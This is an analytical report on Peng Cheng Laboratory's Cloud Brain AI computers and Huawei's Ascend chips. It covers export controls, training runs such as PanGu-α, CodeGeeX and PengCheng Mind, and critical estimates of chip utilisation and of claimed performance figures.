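# Peng Cheng Laboratory, Huawei and China's domestic AI chip strategy

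## Peng Cheng Laboratory, Huawei and the three Cloud Brain computers

Peng Cheng Laboratory is a state research laboratory in Shenzhen that works on networks, computing and artificial intelligence. Guangdong province set it up in 2018, and official documents now call it Pengcheng National Laboratory. Under Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, it began a series of large AI computers called the Cloud Brains. The first used chips from the American company Nvidia. Cloud Brain II used chips from Huawei, a Chinese electronics company also based in Shenzhen, and Gao announced that Cloud Brain III would too. This made the laboratory one of the earliest large customers for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, and its computers provide some of the earliest evidence on whether China can do serious AI work without Nvidia.

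The laboratory is publicly funded, as the title of Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023) indicates, but Shenzhen's published project lists give no budget for the computers. Gao's slides, *Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System of the Peng Cheng Cloud Brain*, with results up to June 2021, give national and local reasons for wanting machines of this size. Cloud Brain II served the government's programme of open AI platforms and its five-year plan for major scientific facilities. It would also strengthen AI research in the region around Shenzhen and meet the city's demand for large AI applications. Gao wanted enough computing power to train large models from scratch, and planned to give those models away so that other Chinese developers could build on them.

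### Chips, petaflops and software

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply and add large tables of numbers very fast, which is most of the work of training or running a neural network. Engineers rate these chips by speed. A teraflops is a trillion operations per second, a petaflops is a thousand teraflops, and an exaflops is a thousand petaflops. Chinese reports often write "P" for petaflops.

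The rating depends on the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser but lets the same chip process more of them per second. Gao rates the Ascend 910, the chip in Cloud Brain II, at 256 teraflops on 16-bit numbers ("half precision", or FP16) and at twice as many operations per second on 8-bit integers. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026), a report from an AI conference in Shanghai, describes a Huawei machine with 1,024 of the newer Ascend 950 chips. The same hardware reaches 1 exaflops at 8-bit precision and 2 exaflops at 4-bit.

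Conventional supercomputers are compared by their speed in 64-bit operations, which is easily confused with speed at other precisions. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) put the new machine's target of 1,000 petaflops alongside the international race to build the first "exascale" computer. That race counts 64-bit operations, but Cloud Brain II's 1,000 petaflops are 16-bit. Its general-purpose processors are far slower. Shenzhen Daily's *Pengcheng Cloud Brain II tops rankings* (2020) lists 2,048 of them at no less than 0.49 teraflops each, or about 1 petaflops in total.

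AI chips also need fast access to data, which they get from stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package. A company that runs short of HBM cannot finish its AI chips, however many processors it has. Large models do not fit on a single chip, so engineers spread them over hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. Slow links between the chips leave expensive processors idle. A supernode is a group of chips with links so fast that software can treat the whole group as one machine. Supernodes suit Huawei because its individual chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, and it can make up some of the difference by using more of them. The idea has spread well beyond Huawei. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reported that almost every major computing vendor at the Shanghai conference had brought a supernode.

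Researchers write a neural network in a framework, usually PyTorch, which began at Meta. Huawei's own framework is MindSpore. A layer of software beneath the framework turns each step of the model into instructions for a particular chip. Nvidia's is CUDA, which developers have refined for well over a decade, and Huawei's is CANN. If CANN has no efficient routine for a step, the model runs slowly on Ascend or does not run at all, and someone has to write the routine. 张 (2026) reported in *鲲鹏昇腾开发者大会2026在京举办 共筑Agentic AI时代算力底座* that Huawei had fully opened CANN's source code, with more than 800 such routines, and had made it compatible with PyTorch. The laboratory started on Ascend about six years earlier, when much less of this software was available.

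### The export controls

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American goods and technology. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to foreign factories that use American equipment to make chips Huawei designed. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the Ascend 910, stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September that year. Huawei then had to rely on stockpiled chips and on Chinese factories with less advanced equipment, chiefly SMIC's.

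Separate rules introduced in October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to anyone in China without a licence. By then Huawei, the obvious domestic supplier, had already lost access to the factory that made its chips. The US government has since changed the limits on Nvidia several times, and in December 2024 it also restricted sales of HBM to China.

It is unclear whether the United States has also sanctioned the laboratory itself. Huawei's listing does not extend to its customers. No listing of the laboratory appears in the Cloud Brain announcements or Shenzhen's project lists, but such documents would be unlikely to include one. A listing would have little effect on the laboratory's ability to buy top AI chips, because the 2022 rules cover every buyer in China. It would matter more for less advanced American goods, such as ordinary servers and test equipment.

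### From 120 petaflops to 16,000

On 3 November 2023, at a forum at Peking University, Gao announced that Cloud Brain III would use Huawei's new Ascend 910C and reach up to 16,000 petaflops. According to Caixin, he said it "will probably be the world's largest" AI computing platform. China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*, a summary of Caixin's reporting, also gives Gao's figures for the two earlier machines and the laboratory's target date at the time for Cloud Brain III.

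| Computer | Chips | Peak speed | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain I | Nvidia | 120 petaflops | 2019 |
| Cloud Brain II | Huawei Ascend 910 | more than 1,000 petaflops | trial operation from October 2020 |
| Cloud Brain III | Huawei Ascend 910C, as of the 2023 announcement | up to 16,000 petaflops | expected around late 2024 to early 2025; partial trial operation in October 2026 |

Cloud Brain II has 4,096 Ascend 910 chips. At 256 teraflops each, they total about 1,050 petaflops.

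Gao gave no chip count for Cloud Brain III, so it has to be estimated from the machine's total of 16,000 petaflops. Outside analysts usually put the 910C at roughly 780 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, which would mean about 20,500 chips. Huawei's own figure is slightly higher. 张 (2026), in *深耕根技术 跃升智能化 华为重磅亮相2026世界智能产业博览会*, described Huawei's 384-chip supernode at a trade fair and gave up to 800 teraflops per chip and 307 petaflops for the whole supernode. At that rate, Cloud Brain III would need 20,000 chips, or about 52 supernodes. Both estimates assume that Gao was counting 16-bit operations, as the laboratory did for Cloud Brain II. If he meant 8-bit operations, about half as many chips would be enough.

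Shenzhen Daily reported that Cloud Brain II moved into an industrial park in Shenzhen's Nanshan district on 15 September 2020. TSMC's shipments to Huawei ended that week. Two months later, the newspaper repeated a claim that the machine was the first "domestic computing system" to top a world storage ranking. Huawei designed its Ascend 910 chips in China, but TSMC made them in Taiwan. The machine is good evidence of what Chinese engineers can design and operate, but it is no evidence that China could manufacture the chips.

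### How far Cloud Brain III has come

The Shenzhen city government publishes a list of major projects each year. *深圳市2026年重大项目清单* has one entry for the "Pengcheng Cloud Brain" network-intelligence facility, under Pengcheng National Laboratory, and another for the facility's civil works. *深圳市2025年重大项目清单* has the same two entries. Neither list includes a number in the facility's name.

The facility is almost certainly Cloud Brain III. 财联社's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026) describes it as the only Shenzhen project on the national list of major scientific facilities for 2021 to 2025, and the wording of the city's entry places the facility in that national class. Gao's slides from around 2021 connect Cloud Brain II with the same national programme, but Cloud Brain II had been running since 2020, and the city had little reason to list building work for it in 2026.

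A place on the list does not tell anyone whether part of the machine already runs, and by the autumn of 2026 part of it did. 睿思网's *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026), a short news item on a Chinese finance portal, reported that 10,000 petaflops had gone into trial operation and that the project had entered a phase of building and operating at the same time. The news came out of a computing conference in Shenzhen on 15 and 16 October. If the item is right, the laboratory had five-eighths of the planned capacity online about a year and a half after the date it had first expected. (Shenzhen's 14,000-petaflop cluster, which started up in March 2026 according to DIGITIMES's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* (2026), is a separate project.)

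None of these reports explains the delay. A chip shortage may be a cause, but the civil works were still on the city's list in 2026, so construction may have delayed the project as much as the hardware did.

The reports from 2026 also do not name the supplier. 睿思网 refers to "domestic" computing power and a domestic supernode design, and 财联社 does not mention the chips. In 2023 that description would have pointed to Huawei, but by 2026 several Chinese companies were selling supernodes and Huawei had moved on to the Ascend 950. Huawei is still by far the most likely supplier, given Gao's announcement and the laboratory's years of work on Ascend, but the public evidence that the finished machine uses 910Cs comes from what Gao said three years earlier.

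### What each side gave the other

Shenzhen Daily described Cloud Brain II as a joint development of Huawei and the laboratory. Huawei contributed four of its Atlas 900 clusters, which use its Ascend chips for AI and its Kunpeng processors for general computing. Gao's slides also list changes to the design. Each node, a unit with eight Ascend chips, went from two Intel-type processors to four Kunpengs. The data connections went from 25 to 100 gigabits a second, and the engineers widened the network between clusters so that all 512 nodes could exchange data without a bottleneck. Gao does not separate the laboratory's share of this work from Huawei's.

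In return, Huawei got a demanding user and a good deal of free labour on its software. In 2021 the laboratory's open-source community, OpenI, ran three campaigns in which developers rewrote existing AI models for MindSpore, tuned their speed and accuracy on Cloud Brain II and submitted them for acceptance. By Gao's count the campaigns produced more than 70 models, over 60% of the ported models in MindSpore's public library. Such a library matters a lot for a new framework, because few researchers will switch if they first have to rebuild every standard model themselves. The 60% share is also a sign of how much MindSpore depended on this one customer.

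The two organisations formalised the arrangement in April 2022. MindSpore's *Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei Set Up a Joint Scientific Research Team* (2022) quotes Tian Yonghong, who ran the laboratory's Cloud Brain research centre, as saying the team would "research, analyze, and optimize" Huawei's Ascend clusters, with Cloud Brain II as the test bed. They had already worked together on models, including the large Chinese language model PanGu-α. The joint team makes the evidence on Ascend's performance harder to assess, because the people best placed to report how well it worked were also responsible for making it work, and some of them were paid by Huawei.

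The result that the Chinese press cites most often has the same problem. In November 2020, Cloud Brain II came first in the IO500, an international ranking of storage systems, with a score of 7,043.99, four times that of the previous year's winner. The laboratory, Tsinghua University and Huawei carried out the test together, Shenzhen Daily reported. The score combines how fast a system reads and writes data with how fast it handles file operations, such as creating or finding files. Fast storage helps with AI training, because a cluster must load huge datasets and regularly save its progress, but a machine with no AI chips could win the IO500.

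Cloud Brain III did the same in June 2026, with a score of 603,334, about 86 times the 2020 score. 科技日报's *603334分，斩获双料第一* (2026) attributes the score to a design in which data travels straight from the network hardware to the solid-state drives. The result shows that the storage system worked some months before the laboratory announced its first 10,000 petaflops, but it is not evidence about the Ascend chips.

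In July 2026 the Cloud Brain project also won a first prize in the State Science and Technology Progress Award (陈, 2026, *“鹏城云脑”获国家科技进步奖一等奖*). The prize is a fair measure of how highly Beijing values the project, but it isn't an independent assessment, because the laboratory belongs to the state. Announcements like these are poor evidence of performance but decent evidence of commitment, since a public laboratory chose Huawei's chips in 2020 and again in 2023, and named a date that outsiders could hold it to. The 1,000 petaflops figure for Cloud Brain II is the number of chips multiplied by the manufacturer's rating, and even Shenzhen Daily attached the word "theoretically" to it. Real training runs reach only a fraction of the peak, because chips sit idle until data or results from other chips arrive, and sometimes break down. Outsiders could learn how large that fraction was on Ascend only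 after someone trained a big model on thousands of the chips and published the timings.

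## What the training runs on Cloud Brain II showed

The best-known model trained on Cloud Brain II is PanGu-α, a Chinese language model from April 2021. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes versions with 2.6 billion, 13 billion and 200 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns in training. The team trained the largest with MindSpore on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips, half of those in the machine. They wanted a Chinese counterpart to GPT-3, OpenAI's mostly English model, which had 175 billion parameters and was available to outsiders only through a restricted online service.

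### Fitting the model onto the chips

The largest version has 207 billion parameters, which take about 750 gigabytes to store. An Ascend 910 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill more than twenty chips. Training takes several times as much memory, because the system also keeps a gradient for every parameter (the direction in which to adjust it) and some running averages for the optimiser, the algorithm that makes the adjustments. By the usual rule of about 16 bytes per parameter, the total is about 3.3 terabytes, enough to fill more than a hundred chips, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation.

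Zeng and colleagues combined five techniques and matched them to the cluster's wiring, where links are fastest inside a server, slower between servers in a rack and slowest between racks.

Inside each server they used operator-level parallelism, which splits the tables of parameters in a layer into eight slices, one for each chip. Each chip does its share of the multiplication, and the chips then combine their partial results. This happens repeatedly within each layer, so the method needs the fastest links.

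They used pipeline parallelism between the servers in a rack. They split the model's 64 layers into 16 stages of four layers, and each server runs one stage and passes its output to the next. This limits communication between servers to the boundaries between stages, but leaves some servers idle at the start and end of each batch. One complete copy of the model occupies 16 servers, or 128 chips.

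The 2,048 chips therefore hold 16 copies of the model. In data parallelism, each copy processes a different part of the batch, and the copies then pool their gradients so that they all make the same adjustment. Much of this exchange can happen while the chips are still calculating, so the slow links between racks matter less.

With data parallelism alone, all 16 copies would store the same optimiser data. Each chip holds about 1.6 billion parameters, which at 16 bytes each would take up 26 of its 32 gigabytes of memory. Optimiser parallelism divides that data among the copies and frees most of the space.

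The fifth technique, rematerialisation, saves memory by doing extra arithmetic, and isn't really a form of parallelism. Training runs forward through the layers to make a prediction and then backward to work out the gradients, and the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward one. The chips throw many of these results away and calculate them again when they need them.

### What MindSpore automated

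MindSpore let the team write PanGu-α almost as if for a single chip, without having to write communication code throughout the model. They added a short annotation to each operation to set how its tables should be cut, and assigned each layer to a stage. The framework then identified where chips needed to exchange data and inserted the commands. It also converted the data when two neighbouring operations cut it differently.

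People still had to choose how to divide the work. Zeng and colleagues leave to future work a search algorithm that would find a good combination across all the techniques. At its developer conference that month, Huawei called MindSpore the industry's first "fully automated parallel framework" and advertised its ability to train models of 200 billion parameters, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei unveils MindSpore 1.2 AI computing framework that supports large model training* (2021). The technical report supports the claim about size, but "fully automated" is an overstatement, because MindSpore automated the tedious part of the job and left the hardest decisions to specialists, some of whom worked for Huawei.

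### Data, losses and benchmark scores

The team started with nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and cleaned it down to 1.1 terabytes. About 65% of this came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 27% from e-books. The filters removed duplicates, advertising and web pages with too little Chinese, as well as documents containing more than three of 724 "sensitive" words. Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction* confirms that the training took place on Cloud Brain II and puts the corpus at about 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

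Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, ended at about 2.49 for the largest model, 2.58 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 2.64 for the smallest. That is a small improvement for a model 16 times the size of the next one down, but the losses aren't directly comparable because the training data differed. The two smaller models learned from a 100-gigabyte selection in which Common Crawl made up 10% of the mix, while the largest learned from a terabyte with 63% Common Crawl.

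On text held back from training, the largest model had a perplexity of 15.59, compared with 17.69 and 19.33 for the two smaller models. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) The held-back text also came from Common Crawl, which probably favoured the largest model. The loss was still falling for all three models when training stopped, and Zeng and colleagues concluded that the models were under-trained.

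The team gave benchmark scores only for the two smaller models. On 16 Chinese-language tasks, the 2.6-billion-parameter version beat CPM, an earlier Chinese model of the same size, on more than 11 when the prompt contained no worked examples and on 14 when it contained several. The team thought better training data was the main reason. The 13-billion-parameter version outperformed the 2.6-billion one on most tasks but was worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

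PanGu-α's developers published samples of the 200-billion-parameter model's poems, stories, summaries and dialogue, and estimated that people would find about 90% of such output acceptable. According to the Peng Cheng Laboratory page, the model's files ran to terabytes and its evaluation was unfinished. Just running the model took 64 chips. So the version that made PanGu-α famous came out with no benchmark results, and the early evidence that it had learned well consists of its loss, perplexity and selected samples.

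### How much computation the run took

The team trained the 200-billion-parameter model on 2,048 chips for only part of the run. It then moved to 1,024 chips so that other experiments could use the rest, which was a sensible way to share a public machine. The batch size halved at the same time, so the team probably dropped eight of the 16 copies of the model.

A standard estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

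*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token on the way forward and four on the way back. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

For PanGu-α, the uncertain quantity is *D*, the number of training tokens. Zeng and colleagues calculate it as steps × batch size × sequence length. Their settings list 130,000 steps with batches of 2,048 sequences and another 130,000 with batches of 1,024, at 1,024 tokens per sequence. These settings give 409 billion tokens and about 5.1 × 10²³ operations, or about 1.6 times GPT-3's total.

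There are good reasons to doubt that figure. The same paper lists how many times the model went through each source of text, and those counts imply a total of only about 318 billion tokens. Some outside tallies of large training runs use a far lower estimate of about 6 × 10²² operations, a fifth of GPT-3's computation, which implies fewer than 50 billion tokens. The settings may describe a schedule that the team planned but had not completed.

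The high figure, 5.1 × 10²³ operations, is also hard to fit into the time available. It would have taken the chips 15 days at full theoretical speed. The training data included web pages from December 2020 and the report came out in April 2021, so the run can hardly have lasted more than four months. The chips would therefore have had to average at least 12% or 13% of their peak speed, including all stoppages. This is possible, but a later team using the same kind of chip barely reached that level at its best. The small gap in loss between the 200-billion-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter one also suggests a short run.

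The claim that PanGu-α proved Ascend "at scale" depends on both model size and training length. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, which shows that the system could hold a larger model. The number of tokens shows how long the system could keep training, which is a separate problem because chips and links fail more often in a longer run. The 2021 report doesn't establish that Ascend had matched OpenAI's training on Nvidia's chips in this second respect.

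### CodeGeeX and the first published speeds

CodeGeeX is a 13-billion-parameter model for writing computer code, built by Tsinghua University, the AI company Zhipu.AI and Huawei. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023) report in *CodeGeeX* that they trained it between April and June 2022 on 1,536 Ascend 910 chips with MindSpore 1.7. The model processed 850 billion tokens.

The training run almost certainly used Cloud Brain II, though the paper never names the machine. Zheng and colleagues thank Peng Cheng Laboratory, Zhipu.AI and a Tsinghua professor for sponsoring the computing. Each of their servers had eight 32-gigabyte Ascend 910s, 192 processor cores and 2,048 gigabytes of memory. Peng Cheng Laboratory's page for *mPanGu-Alpha-53*, a translation model that did run on Cloud Brain II, lists the same configuration. The match isn't conclusive, since Huawei could sell such servers to anyone.

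The team met "numerous unknown technical and engineering challenges", which they attributed to Ascend and MindSpore being newer than Nvidia's chips and the usual frameworks. Much of their work went into fusing operations, so that the chip could do several steps in one go instead of writing each result to memory and reading it back for the next step. They also rewrote layer normalisation, a common operation, so that several cores on the chip could share it, and used a MindSpore tool to pick the fastest version of each matrix multiplication. Finally, they replaced one of the model's standard functions with an approximation that ran faster on the Ascend 910.

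Before these changes, a training step took 15 seconds and handled 2,048 sequences. Afterwards it took 10 seconds and handled 3,072. Throughput rose from 24.2 billion tokens a day to 54.3 billion, a factor of 2.24. The number of processors did not change, so throughput per processor rose by the same factor. The paper's text describes a 224% improvement and a threefold gain per processor, but neither figure fits the measurements. Some of the gain may have come from the larger batch, which spreads communication time over more text.

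These timings imply utilisation of about 12.5% after the changes and 5.6% before them. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 54.3 billion tokens a day requires about 49 petaflops of useful arithmetic. The 1,536 chips had a combined peak of 393 petaflops, going by the 256 teraflops per chip in Gao's slides. Utilisation in large training runs on Nvidia's and Google's chips in those years was typically between 20% and 45%.

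The average speed over the whole run was much lower. Training on 850 billion tokens would have taken 16 days at the top speed and 35 days at the original speed. The run took two months, averaging about 14 billion tokens a day at a utilisation of about 3%. The engineers were still improving the software during the run, so it may have reached the top speed late. But the average was below even the original speed, so stoppages or long periods of debugging probably account for much of the difference.

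The model scored higher than CodeGen-Multi-16B, a slightly larger American model. It solved 22.9% of a set of Python problems on the first attempt, compared with 19.2%, and averaged 18.4% across five programming languages, compared with 16.7%. The competing models were trained on American chips, so Ascend's arithmetic was evidently good enough to produce a competitive model of that size.

After spending two months on Ascend, the team put a lot of effort into rewriting CodeGeeX in PyTorch so that it could test the model and offer it to the public on Nvidia chips. The model could also run on Ascend, but the paper's detailed timings of the finished product all come from Nvidia hardware.

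### The laboratory's later models

The translation model mPanGu-α-53 is an example of a more ordinary use of Cloud Brain II. It has 2.6 billion parameters, covers 53 languages and was trained on only 128 chips. Peng Cheng Laboratory reports that it slightly outscored the winner of a 2021 international translation contest on average. A version tuned for Lao and Mongolian beat Google's translator in three of the four directions between those languages and Chinese, but lost to a Chinese commercial system in three of the four. The laboratory ran the Lao and Mongolian tests itself, on a test set it had not released.

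PengCheng Mind is a much bigger project than PanGu-α and better evidence of endurance. Its largest version has 201 billion parameters. The Peng Cheng Laboratory page for an early release lists the Ascend 910A chip and a beta of the MindSpore 2.0 framework, which dates the work to about 2023. The settings split the job 48 × 4 × 18 ways, which implies 3,456 chips, or 84% of Cloud Brain II if it ran there. Peng Cheng Laboratory says the model had processed 1.5 trillion tokens by a later release.

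| Model | Ascend 910 chips | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, for comparison | none (Nvidia) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| PanGu-α | 2,048, later 1,024 | 207 billion | uncertain, at most about 409 billion | 0.6 to 5.1 × 10²³ |
| CodeGeeX | 1,536 | 13 billion | 850 billion | 6.6 × 10²² |
| mPanGu-α-53 | 128 | 2.6 billion | 880 billion | 1.4 × 10²² |
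| PengCheng Mind | 3,456, inferred from settings | 201 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

If the laboratory's token count is right, PengCheng Mind took nearly six times as much computation as GPT-3. At the 12.5% utilisation CodeGeeX reached, 3,456 chips would have needed about six months to train it. The laboratory describes the training as stable over long periods. A log of failures and restarts would be much better evidence, but a cluster that hardly works can't train a 200-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens.

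The old chips stayed useful for a long time. thu-pacman's *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B* describes a small open model trained on a cluster of Ascend 910As, with a technical report dated December 2025. The training run processed 2.2 trillion tokens. The model's name suggests a connection with PengCheng Mind.

For PCL-Reasoner-V1, one of its recent reasoning models, the laboratory fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of training a model from scratch. The fine-tuning data was 666,000 worked solutions to maths problems, written by DeepSeek's R1 model. The announcement by MindSpore (2025) lists MindSpore 2.6 and a launch script for 128 chips. The settings in the announcement, combined with the four passes over the data that the laboratory later reported, imply about 27 billion tokens of training, less than 2% of PengCheng Mind's total. The model scored 85.7%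 on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 84.2% on the 2025 AIME.

Its successor, *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), came six months later and added reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its answers were right or wrong. This raised the scores to 90.9% and 85.6%, close to those of the DeepSeek model that wrote the original solutions. Lu and colleagues generated all the answers before training on them, rather than alternating between the two as is usual. They did so mainly because they considered it more stable and efficient. This approach also places fewer demands on the hardware and software, because the two steps don't have to be synchronized.

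That training used 64 of the newer Ascend 910C chips, so it provides no evidence about Cloud Brain II and very little about large clusters. Most of the model's ability also came from Qwen and DeepSeek. The project does show that a small team could do respectable fine-tuning on the 910C. For the reinforcement learning, the team used MindSpeed-LLM, a Huawei package that usually runs on PyTorch, so even MindSpore's most loyal user was no longer using it for everything.

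### Customer and supplier as co-authors

The PanGu-α team included Huawei's MindSpore group and its Noah's Ark research laboratory, alongside Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University. Teng Su of Huawei co-wrote both the PanGu-α and CodeGeeX papers. As with the joint research team of 2022, the people who built the system also reported on it and could choose which measurements to publish.

The PanGu-α report says that the model trained "efficiently" on 2,048 chips, but it doesn't give tokens per second, utilisation or total training time. A year later, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Pengcheng-PanGu* that their method could scale efficiently to 4,096 processors, the whole of Cloud Brain II. Supporting that claim would require evidence that doubling the number of chips nearly doubled the speed, and the abstract gives no such figure. The CodeGeeX paper, with lead authors from Tsinghua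 and Zhipu.AI, discloses more, including a "before" figure that is unflattering to Huawei. These papers are too few to prove that Huawei's involvement caused the difference in disclosure, especially as Huawei staff also worked on the CodeGeeX paper.

None of these projects repeated its training on a comparable Nvidia cluster with the same model and data. Such a test would have separated the quality of the chips from the skill of the engineers and the size of the machine. It needn't have been expensive, because the laboratory had versions of its smaller PanGu models for both kinds of chip and could have timed a few hundred steps on each. Without it, there is no way to tell how much the Ascend 910, MindSpore and the team's inexperience with both each contributed to CodeGeeX's 12.5% utilisation.

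The evidence that the chips worked is stronger than the evidence that they worked efficiently. The teams released CodeGeeX and the smaller PanGu-α models, so anyone can download them and test their quality. To check the training speeds, an independent team would need another large Ascend cluster.

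## How Huawei's chips have performed outside the laboratory

In 2025 Huawei reported far higher utilisation on Ascend than CodeGeeX's 12.5%, in training runs much larger than any the laboratory had described. Evidence from other organisations came later and is more mixed.

### Huawei's own results

In April 2025 Huawei described Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters that it had trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. It reported utilisation of more than 50%. By the usual estimate, the training run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, six times as many as PengCheng Mind and more than thirty times as many as GPT-3. If the chips were 910Bs, which seems likely, the run would have taken roughly three months at that utilisation.

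Pangu Ultra uses all its parameters for every token. Many of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. This saves arithmetic, but the chips have to keep sending tokens to the other chips that hold the right experts. Pangu Ultra MoE, which Huawei described a month later, has 718 billion parameters and uses about 39 billion of them for each token. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation. Its engineers had used simulations to find a model design that suited the hardware, so customers training models that weren't designed for Ascend chips should expect lower utilisation.

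These figures would put Ascend level with well-run Nvidia clusters on utilisation. Ascend chips are still slower than Nvidia's best, because utilisation is a share of each chip's own peak speed, and Nvidia's peaks are much higher. Huawei took all the measurements itself.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a June 2025 paper by Pengfei Zuo and colleagues at Huawei and the Chinese start-up SiliconFlow, covers inference, which means running a finished model for users. CloudMatrix384 is a supernode of 384 Ascend 910C chips. Running DeepSeek's R1 model, each chip processed about 6,700 prompt tokens a second or generated about 1,900 output tokens a second. Relative to the chips' peak speed, this beat published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. The Nvidia results came from other groups using different set-ups, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

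### Shenzhen's cluster and its petaflops

The 910C cluster that Shenzhen switched on in March 2026 added 11,000 petaflops to an earlier 3,000. DIGITIMES gives it a "utilization rate" of 92%, which measures demand, so a customer's chips count towards it even while they sit waiting for data. Customers had taken all of the first phase, and nearly 50 companies, universities and institutes had signed up for the second.

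The petaflops figures also call for caution. DIGITIMES puts the whole cluster at roughly 14,000 cards, or 1,000 teraflops per card, but the usual 16-bit figure for a 910C is 780 to 800. Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) gives "more than 10,000" cards for the new part. If the number is close to 10,000, each card would need to deliver 1,100 teraflops. At 800 teraflops per card, the new part would need 13,750 cards and the whole cluster 17,500.

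Neither article states the precision. Assuming 8-bit operations doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because that would double the chip's rating to about 1,600 teraflops, and the new part would then need fewer than 7,000 cards. Perhaps someone rounded each card's speed up to a petaflop, or the cluster has more cards than DIGITIMES thought. If it has 14,000 cards, the headline overstates its 16-bit speed by about a quarter.

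The operators also report a daily failure rate of 0.3 per thousand devices in the first phase, or about one device a day. Global Times repeats a claim that this is significantly lower than at Meta. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about 0.5 per thousand chips per day, and many of them were not caused by the chips. The Chinese operators do not define failure, and without a definition the two rates are too close to rank.

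A third claim is that training a 718-billion-parameter Pangu model reached 93% "linearity", meaning that adding chips brought 93% of the ideal gain in speed. That would be impressive across thousands of chips but not across a few dozen, and DIGITIMES does not give the range. It warns that some technical details read more like engineering briefings than verified disclosures.

### Post-training a DeepSeek model

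On 5 June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and post-training adjusts a finished model with further examples. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that the team used a cluster of at least 1,000 chips. Huawei's partners, which did not include Peng Cheng Laboratory, were the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data.

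Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* gives Huawei the leading role. Shenzhen's statement, which appears in 新浪财经's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级AI大模型* (2026), lists the Loop Area Institute first and Huawei last. It also credits a city computing platform, so the team may have used part of the cluster that opened in March.

Tom's Hardware complained that the announcement had no benchmarks, running time or efficiency figures. The institute published much of this information in July, in *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026). With the open-source recipe for training the model on Ascend, the team got only 11.67% utilisation. Communication between chips took up 52% of the processors' time. The slowest single routine was part of DeepSeek's sparse attention, which uses only selected parts of a long text. That routine spent most of its time moving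 data while the arithmetic units sat idle.

The team raised utilisation to 34.22%. It split the attention layers across two processors instead of four, which cut the traffic between them. It moved the optimiser's data into the host computer's memory and fetched it back in chunks, loading each one while the chip worked on the previous one. It also merged long chains of small operations, which cut one activation function from 5,376 operations per training step to 896 and its time from 1.48 seconds to 0.17. The team also built an AI agent that rewrote other routines, which improved the performance of sparse attention by 9% to 24% and of one normalisation routine nearly twelvefold.

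| Training run | Processors | Measured by | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGeeX, 2022 | 1,536 Ascend 910 | Tsinghua, Zhipu.AI and Huawei | about 12.5% after tuning, calculated from their timings |
| Pangu Ultra, 2025 | 8,192 Ascend | Huawei | over 50% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | about 6,000 Ascend | Huawei | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro post-training, 2026 | about 1,000 Ascend 910C | Loop Area Institute, working with Huawei | 11.67% before tuning, 34.22% after |

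The starting point of 11.67% is the most useful number here because it is close to what an outside customer would get on the first day. It is slightly below CodeGeeX's best figure from four years earlier, although V4-Pro is a much harder model to run. A skilled team with Huawei's help could nearly triple it.

The run was short. 快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026) reported more than 1,500 steps, with the time per step settling at 27 seconds and no numerical breakdowns. That amounts to 11 hours of computing at the final speed, or about 33 at the original one, although the article also mentions several days of continuous training. At 8.4 million tokens per step, the largest batch that Li and colleagues specify in full, the model would have processed about 13 billion tokens, compared with the more than 32 trillion that Tom's Hardware reports for V4-Pro's original training. The model's average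 score on operations-research problems rose from 70% to 77%. The project showed that the 910C can update every parameter of a very large model correctly, but it is weak evidence that the chips could have trained the model from scratch.

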